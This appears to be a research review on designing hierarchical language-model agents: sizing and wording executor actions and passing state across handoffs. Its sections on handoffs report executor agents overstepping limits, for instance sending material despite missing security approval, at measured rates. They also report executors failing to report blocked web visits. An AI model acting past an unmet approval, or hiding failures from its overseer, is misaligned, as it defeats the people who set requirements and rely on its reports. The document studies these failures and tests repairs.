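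A trained policy could also choose from a menu of broad and narrow actions. For a bargaining agent, the menu might contain "bring the price down over the next few turns", "propose a counter price" and "offer the midpoint". The options framework allows this because a single action counts as an option that ends after one step. The policy would learn from results which size works in which state. Chen and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning this way but haven't tried it. Training the executor should take less data if it is a language model, because it can already follow both broad and narrow requests, whereas the robot needed two million extra commands to learn to.

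### Several strategies in one reply

In emotional support, a single strategy can cover only part of a turn. The eight strategies on PPDPP's menu come from ESConv, a dataset of 1,300 support conversations between people. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, found that 2,525 of the dataset's 13,767 supporter replies (18%) used more than one strategy, and one used seven. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, counted turns slightly differently and found 17.7%. In their example, a supporter describes a similar struggle, reassures the other person and then asks a question, all in one turn.

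PPDPP's planner can't specify that reply because it picks only one strategy per turn. Spreading the three strategies over three turns would use three of the eight available turns, and the other person's responses in between would change the conversation.

A developer could make every combination of strategies a separate action, but the number of actions grows quickly. Bai and colleagues found 258 distinct sequences of strategies in ESConv, or 193 after merging consecutive repeats of the same strategy. They trained a model to choose among the 193. In testing, it used only 23, never combined more than two strategies, and matched the human supporter's sequence 11% of the time. Another of their models, which chose each strategy just before writing that part of the reply, used 61 sequences and matched the supporter's sequence 19% of the time.

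Choosing one strategy after another also keeps the menu small. In one of Zhu and colleagues' designs, the model picks a strategy, writes the matching text and then decides whether to add another, up to three. A two-layer agent could do something similar if the policy picked strategies until it chose "stop", and only then called the executor. With a menu of eight strategies and "stop", the policy could choose among 584 sequences of one to three strategies.

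Whether combining strategies helps the person is less clear. Zhu and colleagues tested their models on 130 cases, with GPT-5 playing the person seeking help and judging the result. The model limited to one strategy per turn succeeded in 13.85% of conversations. The two that could combine strategies succeeded in 16.15% and 17.69%, or three and five more conversations. In a separate test on recorded dialogues, these two models combined strategies in only 1.1% and 2.7% of their replies, so the freedom to combine them can hardly explain much of the gain.

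Zhu and colleagues also report success rates of 34.62% and 40%, but those versions had extra training in reasoning and reinforcement learning that the one-strategy model lacked. All of these systems also use one fine-tuned model both to choose the strategies and to write the text, so they don't test a handoff.

Bai and colleagues' human ratings are some evidence for larger actions. Six raters with a background in psychology judged replies to 25 conversations. They preferred replies by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose prompt allowed several strategies, to those of the original human supporters (5.28 and 5.60 out of 7 overall, against 4.42). But the raters said they tended to favour long, comprehensive replies, and they judged single replies rather than whole conversations. Of the models Bai and colleagues trained, the one that most often matched human sequences received the lowest ratings, which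 makes matching a poor target for training.

Both language models combined strategies more often than people did, so a policy directing them could make broader choices. It could choose among the three stages of support in the theory behind ESConv: exploring the problem, comforting the person and moving towards action. The language model would then decide which strategies to combine in each reply. None of these studies tried this, but it would take little effort to compare with the eight-strategy menu.

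### Four kinds of action in Minecraft

*OpenHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of abstract action on more than 800 tasks in Minecraft. The upper layer was a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text and learned by imitating recorded play. A smaller game-playing policy turned the upper layer's choices into key presses and mouse movements, so the system is closer to the robot systems than to an agent with a language model as executor.

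A skill names a whole activity, such as "chop down trees". A motion describes movement without an object, such as "go forward". A grounded action gives a verb, an object and the object's position on the screen. The fourth kind uses codes a model learned from the recordings. The table gives average success rates in percent. The last row is for a model that outputs key presses and mouse movements without any abstract actions.

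| Kind of action | Moving and gathering | Game menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 11.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Motions | 27.4 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Grounded actions | 37.1 | 6.7 | 26.5 |
| Learned codes | 24.4 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| No abstract actions | 27.0 | 25.8 | 10.0 |

Grounded actions average higher than the other three kinds in every column, though only barely for game menus. Wang and colleagues still conclude from individual tasks that no kind of action is best everywhere. Motions succeeded nearly every time at killing a sheep, and skills succeeded 95% of the time at chopping down trees. The last row also supports their conclusion, because every kind of abstract action did much worse than none at crafting items in game menus, which takes exact clicks.

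The comparison also mixes the size of the actions with the quality of the executor, because each kind of action had its own separately trained low-level policy. A second experiment, in which Wang and colleagues trained single models to write the abstract action and then the key presses, shows how much this can matter. Success in combat rose from 4.3% to 25.6% for motions but only from 26.5% to 27.4% for grounded actions, which reduced the gap between them from 22 points to less than two.

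So the separate low-level policy seems to have carried out motions badly in combat, and the motions themselves were probably not too vague. Part of the improvement may come from the training data, since the single models trained on more than twice as much. They were also slower. The one using motions ran at about one frame per second, compared with 3.75 for the two-layer version. Still, a poor score for one kind of action is not enough reason to redesign the menu, because the same menu may work with a better executor.

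### Subtasks without boundaries

When several executors work at once, a vague action can also leave unclear which executor does what. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a research question among subagents, which are language models that search in parallel. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

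Each subagent had made a reasonable choice about what to cover, but none could avoid the overlap because they could not see each other's choices. Only the lead agent had the information to divide the question, and its instructions had left that decision to the subagents.

Anthropic's remedy was to have the lead agent write more detailed instructions. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes from the post, each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Early versions also divided the work too finely, using as many as 50 subagents for a simple query. These are engineers' observations of their own product, without a measured comparison of short and detailed instructions.

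A trained policy with a fixed menu can't write boundaries for each new question. Its developer has to add a slot to the instruction for a boundary, such as a time period or a list of sources, and then train the policy to fill the slot or have a program fill it.

### Testing the size of an action

A developer can test a menu before a full training run by looking at the spread of results within one action. The test starts from a saved state, such as a half-finished negotiation. The executor receives the same instruction 20 times, and the program plays each reply through to the end several times. If G is the final score and y is the executor's reply, the variance of the scores has two parts:

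Var(G) = Var(E[G | y]) + E[Var(G | y)]

The first part measures action aliasing in that state, and the second comes from chance in the rest of the conversation. With only a few playthroughs per reply, chance also makes the reply averages look more different than they are, so the developer should correct for that. The executor's sampling temperature must also be above zero. Deng and colleagues set it to zero, so their executor gives the same reply to the same prompt, and the test would need many similar states instead of one.

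With the flexible seller, the first part is about 0.035, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.19. The developer can compare that standard deviation with the gap in average score between the two best actions in that state. If the best action leads the next by only 0.05, the executor's choice of price matters more than the policy's choice of strategy. Sorting the replies by score may then show which feature makes the difference, and the developer can split the action along that feature or make the feature an argument of the action.

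Reading the replies also shows which decisions the instruction left open. For each one, the developer should ask whether it affects the result and which layer has the information to make it well. The choice between "great bike" and "nice bike" can stay with the executor. Setting the price requires both the buyer's target, which the executor has, and experience of how sellers respond, which only the policy gets from training. Either the executor has to pass the target up, or the policy has to send a relative offer down.

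Some items may never be worth choosing. The bargaining menu includes "greetings", an instruction for the buyer to say hello or chat, but Deng and colleagues start every negotiation with a fixed exchange in which both sides say "Hi". Another greeting uses up one of eight turns and incurs a small penalty. The menu also includes "answer a question", an instruction for the buyer to give information about the product, although the seller is the one who has that information.

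Counting how often the trained policy picks each item will reveal such cases, but a low count isn't enough reason to delete an item. The policy may have tried it too rarely, or the executor may carry it out badly. A fairer test is to force the item in a random sample of states and compare the scores with those of the policy's usual choice. A few items are worth keeping even if they are rarely used. For example, the buyer needs "deny confirmation" when a seller asks it to confirm a price it never offered.

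Items can also be too small. If "affirm confirmation" and "agree with the proposal" lead to interchangeable replies, the policy uses training data to learn a distinction that has no effect, and the developer can merge them. If the policy nearly always follows one item with another, a single longer action could replace the pair. The policy would then have fewer decisions to learn, but it could no longer choose a different second step after seeing the result of the first.

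## Wording each action so that it means the same thing every time

Every item on the menu needs a sentence that tells the executor what to do. The policy learns one value for each item in a given state, so the sentence has to produce much the same behaviour whenever the policy picks that item.

### Templates, paraphrases and generated instructions

The simplest way to word the actions is to give each one a fixed sentence, as in the bargaining agent's lookup table. This adds no variation of its own, and with eleven actions a developer can test every sentence before training. But if a sentence is badly worded, the executor will misread it every time. The policy then learns that the action is worthless and stops choosing it, which looks like a sensible preference in the log.

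Fixed text can also have different effects in different conversations. *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* used one template to instruct three small language models to list the supporting and opposing points before replying. In a discussion of school resources, the share of replies that rebutted the previous speaker fell from 25% to 9%. In a discussion of land use, it rose from 19% to 27%, though that rise could be chance.

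A developer can instead write several paraphrases of each action and have the program pick one at random. If one paraphrase in five is bad, it ruins a fifth of the attempts rather than all of them. But the policy then learns an average over the wordings, so random paraphrasing performs somewhat worse than the best wording for a given state, if the developer can find it.

The third choice is to have a language model write a new instruction each turn. The instruction can then use details of the conversation, as in "ask whether the scratched frame justifies a lower price". But the model can also change the action. "Propose a counter price" might become "ask politely whether the seller could go lower", which makes no offer. If the developer later replaces the model that writes the instructions, the policy's learned values go out of date even though the executor is the same.

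When a policy chooses from a fixed set of actions, the best default is to word each action as a fixed sentence with slots for prices and names. This gives the language model most of the useful detail and keeps the rest of the wording constant.

### Split actions and merged actions

Poor wording can split one action into several. If the rendering says "make a counter-offer" on one turn and "respond to the seller's price" on another, the executor may name a figure the first time and only complain the second time. The log then shows the same action with different results, as it would if the seller were unpredictable.

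Wording can also merge two actions into one. PPDPP's emotional-support menu has separate items for reflecting feelings and for restating what the person said. A counsellor reflects feelings by naming the emotion, as in "you sound hurt", and restates by repeating the events, as in "so your manager gave the project to someone else". Deng and colleagues' instruction for reflection is "The Therapist acknowledges the Patient's feelings about the situation they described." Their instruction for restatement is "The Therapist acknowledges the Patient's feelings by paraphrasing their situation." Both instructions require the executor to acknowledge feelings, and "It must hurt to lose that project after all your work" would satisfy either.

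If the executor replies to both items in this way, the log will show a distinction that never reached the patient. Merging the items would lose a real difference between two counselling techniques, so it is better to try rewording them first, for example as "Name the emotion the patient seems to feel, without retelling the events" and "Retell the events in your own words, without naming an emotion".

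### "Stove" and "hot plate"

The most detailed measurements of split actions come from robots. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) tested two VLAs, π0 and π0.5, in simulation. π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". In another comparison, "fire up the stove" always worked, while the more ordinary "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time.

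The usual remedy is to train the robot on several phrasings of each task. A multilingual robot study that Watts and Cui cite found that seven phrasings per task roughly halved sensitivity to wording. Watts and Cui's version of π0 had already been trained this way, which by their measurements raised success on naturally worded requests by a fifth. Large gaps remained, however: "Purple eggplant goes on the sponge" succeeded 69% of the time, but only 8% without the word "purple".

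Some of these effects held for both robots. Saying "dish" instead of "plate" lowered π0's score by 19 points and π0.5's by 56. Others reversed, and adding "purple" on a different eggplant task lowered the score by 30 points. Even changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the score by 44 points.

Watts and Cui searched for large gaps, so these examples show how bad the problem can get, not how bad it usually is. The effect also depended on training. Among pairs of phrasings for tasks in π0.5's fine-tuning data, 44% differed significantly, compared with 5% for other tasks, which is about what chance alone would produce. The lower figure doesn't mean the robot is more dependable on unfamiliar tasks, because an executor that ignores its instructions also looks insensitive to wording.

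To test how much better wording could help, Watts and Cui ran a phrase search. A language model wrote 16 phrasings of a task, the simulator scored each one, and the model received the scores before writing the next 16, for three rounds. With ordinary instructions, π0 did 21 points better on tasks whose objects appeared in its training language than on the rest. With the best phrase for each task, the gap shrank to 3 points, which suggests that much of π0's apparent trouble with new objects came from the words used for them. The best phrases kept their advantage on scene layouts that were not used to choose them.

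This search takes many trial runs per task, so Watts and Cui also looked for rules that would carry over to new tasks. They gave a language model the scored phrasings and asked it for a short list of rules, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish", or replacing "onto" with "on". Before the robot moves, another language model rewrites the incoming instruction once, following these rules.

With π0.5, the rules raised average success from 93.6% to 97.8% on ten held-out tasks from the set it had been fine-tuned on, but made no difference on ten tasks from outside that set. The largest improvement came from replacing "hot plate" and similar terms with "stove", which raised success by 45 points on about nine of the 200 test instructions. Asking for rules that help on average worked better for Watts and Cui than demanding rules that hold on every task, which produced a list that changed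 little and gained nothing.

With π0, the gains were 16 to 27% in relative terms, or four to seven percentage points, because π0 had succeeded only about a quarter of the time. On everyday requests, a rewriter without rules achieved part of the gain. On the benchmark's own twelve instructions, however, rewriting without rules lowered success from 36.1% to 30.5%. Twelve instructions are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason not to rewrite instructions that already work. A developer with a fixed menu of actions can put the best phrase for each one in the lookup table. Rewriting rules are more useful when a language model or a user writes the instructions.

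### Where the meaning gets lost

A vision-language-action model (VLA) has one part that processes language and images and another that turns the result into movement. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) investigates which part fails when the wording of an instruction changes. Its ten tasks share the same scene, so the robot can tell them apart only by the instruction. Paraphrasing the instructions cut the success rate of one robot policy, VLA-Adapter, from 98% to 47%.

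The movements predicted for each paraphrase were compared with those predicted for all ten original instructions from the same camera view. The closest match was the correct task in 67.5% of cases for VLA-Adapter and 94.1% for π0.5, compared with 10% by chance. Most paraphrases still pointed the robot towards the right task, even when the movements weren't accurate enough to complete it.

Yin and Zhang then ran an original instruction and its paraphrase in the same scene. They replaced the paraphrase's language features with the original's just before the final block of VLA-Adapter's action module, and the success rate rose from 60% to 96%. This shows that the failure came through those features. It doesn't show that the paraphrase's own features still held the meaning, because the swap supplied the correct meaning from the original.

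In another experiment, they used eight tasks to find 32 directions in which the features of paraphrases consistently differ from those of originals, then removed those directions from the features of the other two tasks. Success rose from 55% to 90% in only 20 attempts, even though the change gave the robot no information about the task at hand. Apparently the features still carried the meaning, but the new wording had shifted them in a way that the action module couldn't handle.

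The repair encodes the instruction with a separate, frozen text encoder and trains the action module from scratch. It raised VLA-Adapter's success rate on paraphrased instructions from 46.8% to 70.9%. For π0.5, whose training data was much more varied, the gain was only two percentage points.

This explanation may not apply to a language-model executor, where the same network reads the instruction and writes the reply. The training data differ too. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot training sets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

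### Why two wording tests can disagree

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six robot policies on two tests of reworded instructions, LIBERO-Para and the language part of LIBERO-Plus. With the original instructions, all six scored within 1.6 points of one another. On LIBERO-Para, their scores ranged from 51% to 82%. The policies ranked differently on LIBERO-Plus, and the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.60. Cosmos Policy came fifth on LIBERO-Para but second on LIBERO-Plus, while GR00T-N1.7 dropped from third on LIBERO-Para to fifth on LIBERO-Plus.

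LIBERO-Para substitutes other expressions for the action or the object, while LIBERO-Plus rewrites the whole instruction. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a plate that becomes "the flat surface used for holding food". LIBERO-Plus can also add distracting context, as *See What Matters* (2026) notes. A policy may handle many synonyms and still be poor at identifying an object from its function, or the reverse.

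Part of the disagreement is noise. Cosmos Policy took second place by 0.05 points, and both tests put the same systems first and last. Even so, a single score for "robustness to wording" isn't enough to choose an executor. The test should vary the wording in the same way the rendering will. If only a product name in a slot changes, the developer should test unusual product names.

### Language models are less sensitive

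Rewording instructions also lowers language models' performance, but much less than it lowers these robots' performance. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reworded 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports results for two small models on science questions. The table shows some results from both papers beside Yin and Zhang's robot results, as percentages.

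| Executor | Task | Original wording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA (robot) | Moving objects | 72.0 | 4.5 |
| VLA-Adapter (robot) | Moving objects | 98.2 | 46.8 |
| π0.5 (robot) | Moving objects | 93.0 | 73.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Easy science questions | 84 | 74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Checkable instructions | 61.6 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 | Checkable instructions | 95.9 | 93.3 |

In the last two rows, the model had to pass both the original prompt and one rewording, which is a stricter measure. It earned no credit for a prompt that it failed at first and passed after rewording, so average accuracy fell by less than the table suggests. GPT-5 scored 90.4% when it had to pass the original and three rewordings.

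Rigid scoring can exaggerate the effect of wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 prompt templates on seven language models. With a rigid scoring method, Gemma-2's accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%. When another language model judged whether the answers were correct, the standard deviation across templates was only half a percentage point. But averages can hide changes in individual answers, and a policy that acts turn by turn will encounter those changes. Human graders found that for 27% of the questions they checked, at least one template changed whether the answer was right.

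The evidence closest to a working executor comes from agents that use tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They had GPT-4o rewrite each task as a hurried person might type it, with typos and abbreviations. Most of the leading models did almost as well on the rewritten customer-service tasks, but several did clearly worse on GAIA, a set of open-ended research questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that few actions make sense in a customer-service case, so a slight misreading can do little harm. On a research question, a misreading can start a different search, and later steps build on the mistake.

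This suggests that "propose a counter price" is safer to reword than "comfort the patient", which allows many kinds of reply. *AlienBench* (2026) shows how much rewording an open-ended request can change the reply. It asks models to describe a creature from another planet and scores the structural novelty of the result. Mistral Large 4 was the model most affected by wording. Its average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six versions of the request, which differed in small ways, such as "imagine" or "picture" and "creature" or "organism".

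### How small losses add up

A modest loss per step becomes a large one when a task has many steps. Take an invented executor that succeeds on 95% of steps with familiar wording and 60% with unfamiliar wording. If the rendering produces unfamiliar wording a fifth of the time, the average is:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88

If each step succeeds 88% of the time, a task that needs ten successful steps in a row succeeds 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 28% of the time. With familiar wording throughout, each step would succeed 95% of the time and the task 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time.

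The calculation assumes that the rendering picks the wording independently at each step. If the unfamiliar wording instead appears in every step of one task in five, overall success is about 48%, because those tasks almost always fail but the others are unaffected. The average success rate per step is 88% in both cases, so a developer also needs to know how the unfamiliar wording is distributed across tasks.

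It also assumes that a failed step ends the task. Suppose instead that the agent can detect the failure and retry once, and that the chance of success depends only on the wording. Repeating the same sentence then raises ten-step success to about 71%, and drawing a new wording raises it to about 87%. This is a good reason to keep a second tested sentence for each action besides the default.

### A wording test to run before training

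A developer can test for split and merged actions using only the executor, before any policy exists. The test for the bargaining menu could run as follows.

1. **Save 50 states.** These should be half-finished negotiations in which a buyer could reasonably take any of the actions under test.

2. **Write seven paraphrases of each sentence.** *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a suitable method for robot instructions. One language model wrote ten candidates, with orders to preserve every object, attribute, relation and goal. A different model compared each candidate with the original, and a similarity score removed those that had drifted too far. Eleven actions give only 77 paraphrases, so a person can read them all as well.

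3. **Run the executor on every combination.** Eleven actions, eight wordings and 50 states make 4,400 short replies, with no simulated seller. The original sentence should run twice in each state, because Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often give different results on identical attempts.

4. **Guess the action from the reply.** A person or another language model sees the dialogue, the reply and the menu, but not the instruction, and names the action that the reply carries out. If one wording of "propose a counter price" leads to the right guess 90% of the time and another 60%, the wording splits the action. If the guesses mix up two actions under every wording, either the sentences merge them or the executor can't tell them apart.

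5. **Compare the decisions that matter.** Two wordings may both produce counter-offers, but if one leads to an average offer of 160 dollars and the other to 175, the wording has still split the action.

6. **Check the winners on new states.** Picking the best of eight sentences rewards luck. If all eight have a true rate of 80%, the best of them will score about 88% on average over 50 replies.

The developer should then store the chosen sentences with the policy's weights and treat any later edit as a change to the action itself. The developer should rerun the test after every edit, even one that only corrects a capital letter.

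## Passing the executor the state it needs

A well-tested instruction can still fail if it refers to something missing from the executor's input. The policy chooses an action from one view of the task, and the executor carries it out from another. Information can be lost both when the executor receives its instruction and when the policy receives the result.

### One instruction, two results

Suppose the seller of the 200-dollar bicycle offers early on to accept 160 dollars from a buyer who collects it today. Several turns later, the policy picks the action "hold the seller to the earlier offer". To save tokens, the program gives the executor only the most recent messages. Those messages include the offer in only half of all negotiations.

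When the executor can see the offer, it quotes 160 and the seller agrees, which scores 0.8 on Deng and colleagues' measure. When it can't, it makes up a figure, the seller objects, and they settle at 190, which scores 0.2. If p is the chance that the executor has the fact it needs, the policy again learns only an average:

Q(s, a) = p · Q(fact present) + (1 − p) · Q(fact missing) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

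If "propose a counter price" reliably leads to a deal at 170, it scores 0.6, so the policy will choose that instead. The policy could learn to hold the seller to the offer only when the executor can see the offer, but the policy's state would have to show what is in the executor's prompt.

A developer can test for this fault by giving the executor everything the policy saw in a sample of states. If scores rise, the normal handoff leaves out something important. The log may also contain signs of the fault, such as the executor inventing a figure or asking a question the user has already answered.

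Most of the measurements below come from language-model orchestrators. A policy that fills in a fixed template won't garble a request the way an orchestrator can, but it leaves out anything the template has no slot for.

### Facts and formats that never arrive

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li et al., 2026) describes a task from GAIA2, a test in which agents work with apps such as email and a calendar. The agent had to find which postal code in an apartment catalogue had the lowest property crime rate and save every loft in that postal code. The orchestrator already had the rates for 18 of the 30 postal codes. It told a subagent to look up the other 12 and compare all 30, but didn't pass on the 18 rates.

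The lowest rate among the subagent's 12 postal codes was 12.17, while one of the other 18 had a rate of 3.44. The subagent couldn't make the comparison, so it requested the missing figures. If it had used the lowest rate it could see, it would have saved lofts in the wrong area even though all 12 lookups were correct.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a similar loss occurs. The benchmark tests whether language models can build working agents for businesses. An orchestrator interviews a simulated customer and plans the work, and a coding subagent writes the program. Each call to the subagent starts a new conversation with only what the orchestrator writes, although files from earlier calls remain in the workspace.

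The orchestrator's prompt specifies that attached documents arrive in a field called "file_data". If the orchestrator paraphrases this and leaves out the name, the subagent has to guess it. In one build, the orchestrator wrote that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent's code looked for fields called "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished agent never read the contract it had to review.

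Srivastava and colleagues checked 292 builds by seven models. In 29 of them, the orchestrator had the field name but never passed it on, and the finished program couldn't read attachments. This happened in 24 of the 42 builds of a compliance agent, which checks documents for policy violations. Those 24 builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

That gap overstates the effect of the missing name. No build by Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3 lost the name, and those builds make up 12 of the 18 unaffected compliance builds, so the comparison is partly between stronger and weaker models. Two compliance builds by the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, had closer scores, with 0.37 for the one without the field name and 0.50 for the one with an instruction to decode the "file data".

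Telling the orchestrator to "include relevant context" didn't prevent the loss, because the orchestrator could not predict which detail the subagent would need. The loss was rare (1 build in 42) on a task whose specification mentioned decoding "file_data". It never occurred when Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked in Claude Code or Codex, where the same agent reads the specification and writes the code. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the subagent the specification as a file, so that no model has to reword it. Having a program fill in the prices and names protects a bargaining agent's instructions in the same way.

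### Web searches through a second model

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one model has to search the web through another. The tasks were to find the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' economic growth rates, and the launch years of products. Each request covered several independent facts, so the tasks were easy to divide. Half of the test conditions used facts from before the models' training data ended, and half used newer ones.

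Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B) each worked in four setups. Depending on the setup, a model answered from memory, searched the web itself, had to delegate every question, or could choose whether to delegate. When it delegated, a second copy of the same model searched in a fresh context and returned only its final answer. The table gives average accuracy across models and datasets.

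| Setup | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Delegation required | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Delegation optional | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Delegation barely lowered scores when the orchestrator was likely to know the subject already, but lowered them by about ten points when it wasn't. The effect varied widely between models. On recent growth rates, GPT-5 fell from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 with required delegation, and that result accounts for more than a third of the average gap between those two setups. Claude gained five points from delegation on the same questions. Qwen did better with required delegation in six of its eight conditions.

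Some of the losses occurred because orchestrators added false details to the question. Asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its executor to find the release year of a song with that title by the band Lord Huron. The executor answered 2015, the song's release year, which was the wrong answer for the book. For another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5 asked its executor about a film. The executor came across the right book three times in its search results but still guessed 1913.

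The details GPT-5 added were much more reliable for familiar books. When it had to delegate and specified the kind of work, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for new ones. As a single agent, it was right in 63% of its first searches for new books. The single agent could also recover more easily from a bad guess because it had both the user's question and the search results.

Another cause was that executors didn't report failed page visits. In one example, the orchestrator told its executor to get a growth rate from the World Bank's website, which blocked the visit. The executor didn't report the block, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked too. On items where a website refused access, single agents answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% under required delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The affected items may not have been equally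 hard in each setup, but the gap is larger than the difference in accuracy across all items.

Orchestrators also rejected some correct answers. One executor reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, and the orchestrator overruled it because it recalled 2022. Orchestrators openly challenged correct answers only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, too rarely to explain much of the loss. More often, they sent the same question out again after a correct answer (6.4% of the time for older facts and 8.8% for newer ones), which mainly wasted calls.

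Stojanovska and colleagues tried two prompt fixes, and neither helped much. When delegation was required, telling executors to report inaccessible pages raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates from 0.35 to 0.44, still less than half its single-agent score. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.64. Telling models not to repeat equivalent searches barely changed how often they repeated them.

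Banning added details could also do harm, because correct ones are useful. For a book called *Sebring*, the orchestrator added the author's name, which helped the executor find the right work. It may be safer to pass the user's exact words alongside the orchestrator's version and mark any additions as guesses, though Stojanovska and colleagues didn't test this.

For a policy that picks from a menu, false details are a risk mainly when a language model fills the slots or writes the instruction. Unreported failures are a risk however the policy's choice is turned into an instruction. If "look up the price of similar bicycles" fails because a website blocks access, the policy should be told that the site was inaccessible. If it sees only a poor result, it may learn that looking up prices is a bad idea.

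### Requirements that turn into remarks

A handoff can mention a requirement but suggest that the executor may ignore it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using invented office tasks. In one task, a company wants to send a redacted summary to an outside vendor before a deadline. A reviewer model correctly finds that the required security approval is missing. The handoff to the executor mentions the approval but calls it "a formality" that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and tries to send the summary anyway.

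The main experiment had 1,296 runs across six model configurations, and in every run the reviewer had identified the obstacle. When the handoff carried the reviewer's finding unchanged, no executor chose a forbidden action. Several rounds of summarising weakened the finding in 97.2% of handoffs, and 31.9% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Leaving the unresolved approval to the next agent weakened the finding in fewer handoffs (76.7%), but more runs ended in a forbidden action (60.8%).

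Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, by adding up to four pieces of information:

- a stop label, which marks the action as blocked;
- the prerequisite, such as security approval;
- the person or body that can grant it;
- a fallback, meaning what the executor may do in the meantime.

Each handoff was run through two executor setups. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the executor recognised the obstacle and the percentage in which it chose a forbidden action.

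| Information added | Recognised the obstacle | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 85.2 |
| All four | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| All except the stop label | 40.6 | 7.0 |
| All except the prerequisite | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| All except who can grant it | 92.2 | 0.0 |
| All except the fallback | 91.4 | 0.0 |

Omitting the stop label caused most of the forbidden actions. In a separate comparison, adding only the label reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite reduced them to 73.4%. Telling an executor that approval is missing apparently does not reliably make it stop.

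The experiment's setup favours the label, however. The instructions required the executor to respect explicit obstacles but let it act despite caveats. An executor with more cautious instructions might need the label less. Besides adding text, the repairs also updated related status fields and sometimes the recommended action. The other three pieces of information are still useful, because an executor told only that it must stop has no information about whom to ask or what it can do instead.

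A bargaining agent could lose a requirement in the same way. Suppose the user's rule is "Do not agree to more than 150 dollars unless I approve it", and a summary records this as "The user likes to approve prices above 150". If the policy then picks "agree with the proposal", the executor could accept 165 dollars without contradicting the summary.

### Safe actions that hide a damaged handoff

Sun and colleagues also left the damaged handoffs unchanged and told the executor to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but the requirement was still too weak in 95.3% of the handoffs. A test of only the final action would have missed nearly all of this damage.

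The damage matters because another agent may later use the same handoff without making that check. A handoff can also be damaged before any forbidden action occurs. In a comparison of summarising methods, light summaries weakened a quarter of the requirements but caused no forbidden actions. With an ordinary handoff, every requirement lost its force and the rate of forbidden actions reached 54.2%.

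Rewards can also fail to reveal that the policy left out requirements. If a cautious executor makes up for the omission, the policy still gets full reward and the developer has no reason to inspect the handoff. The problem may appear only when a less cautious executor replaces the first, and the developer may then blame the new executor.

Developers should therefore score the handoff separately, by comparing it with the information it came from. An automatic checker can do part of this. Sun and colleagues had five language models judge 240 handoffs, and the majority verdict matched their automatic checker 93% of the time on whether the requirement still had force. The two matched only 65% of the time on whether the handoff preserved who was responsible, so a person should check that part.

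### Losing half-finished work

An executor that gets stuck may already have done useful work. In many orchestrated systems, the upper layer can change an executor's instructions or tools only by waiting for it to finish and then starting a new one. The new executor receives the old one's report but not its full working history, so it may repeat searches that have already failed.

Feng and colleagues let a subagent pause, ask for help and then continue with its history intact. In each message to the orchestrator, the subagent describes its progress and what is blocking it, requests a particular change, and includes evidence from its tools. In one case, the subagent needed Greenland's 2020 population as Wikipedia gave it on 1 January 2021. After about two dozen search steps, it had found only later figures and asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it an example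 query and a tool for running code, and the same subagent found the answer in its next step.

On GAIA2, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the executor, this system succeeded on 55.5% of tasks, compared with 43.0% for the system from *AOrchestra*, which creates new subagents only after earlier ones finish. The two systems differ in other ways, so pausing may not explain the whole gap. Feng and colleagues tested this more directly by taking away tools at random while subagents were working. Subagents that could ask for help recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps.

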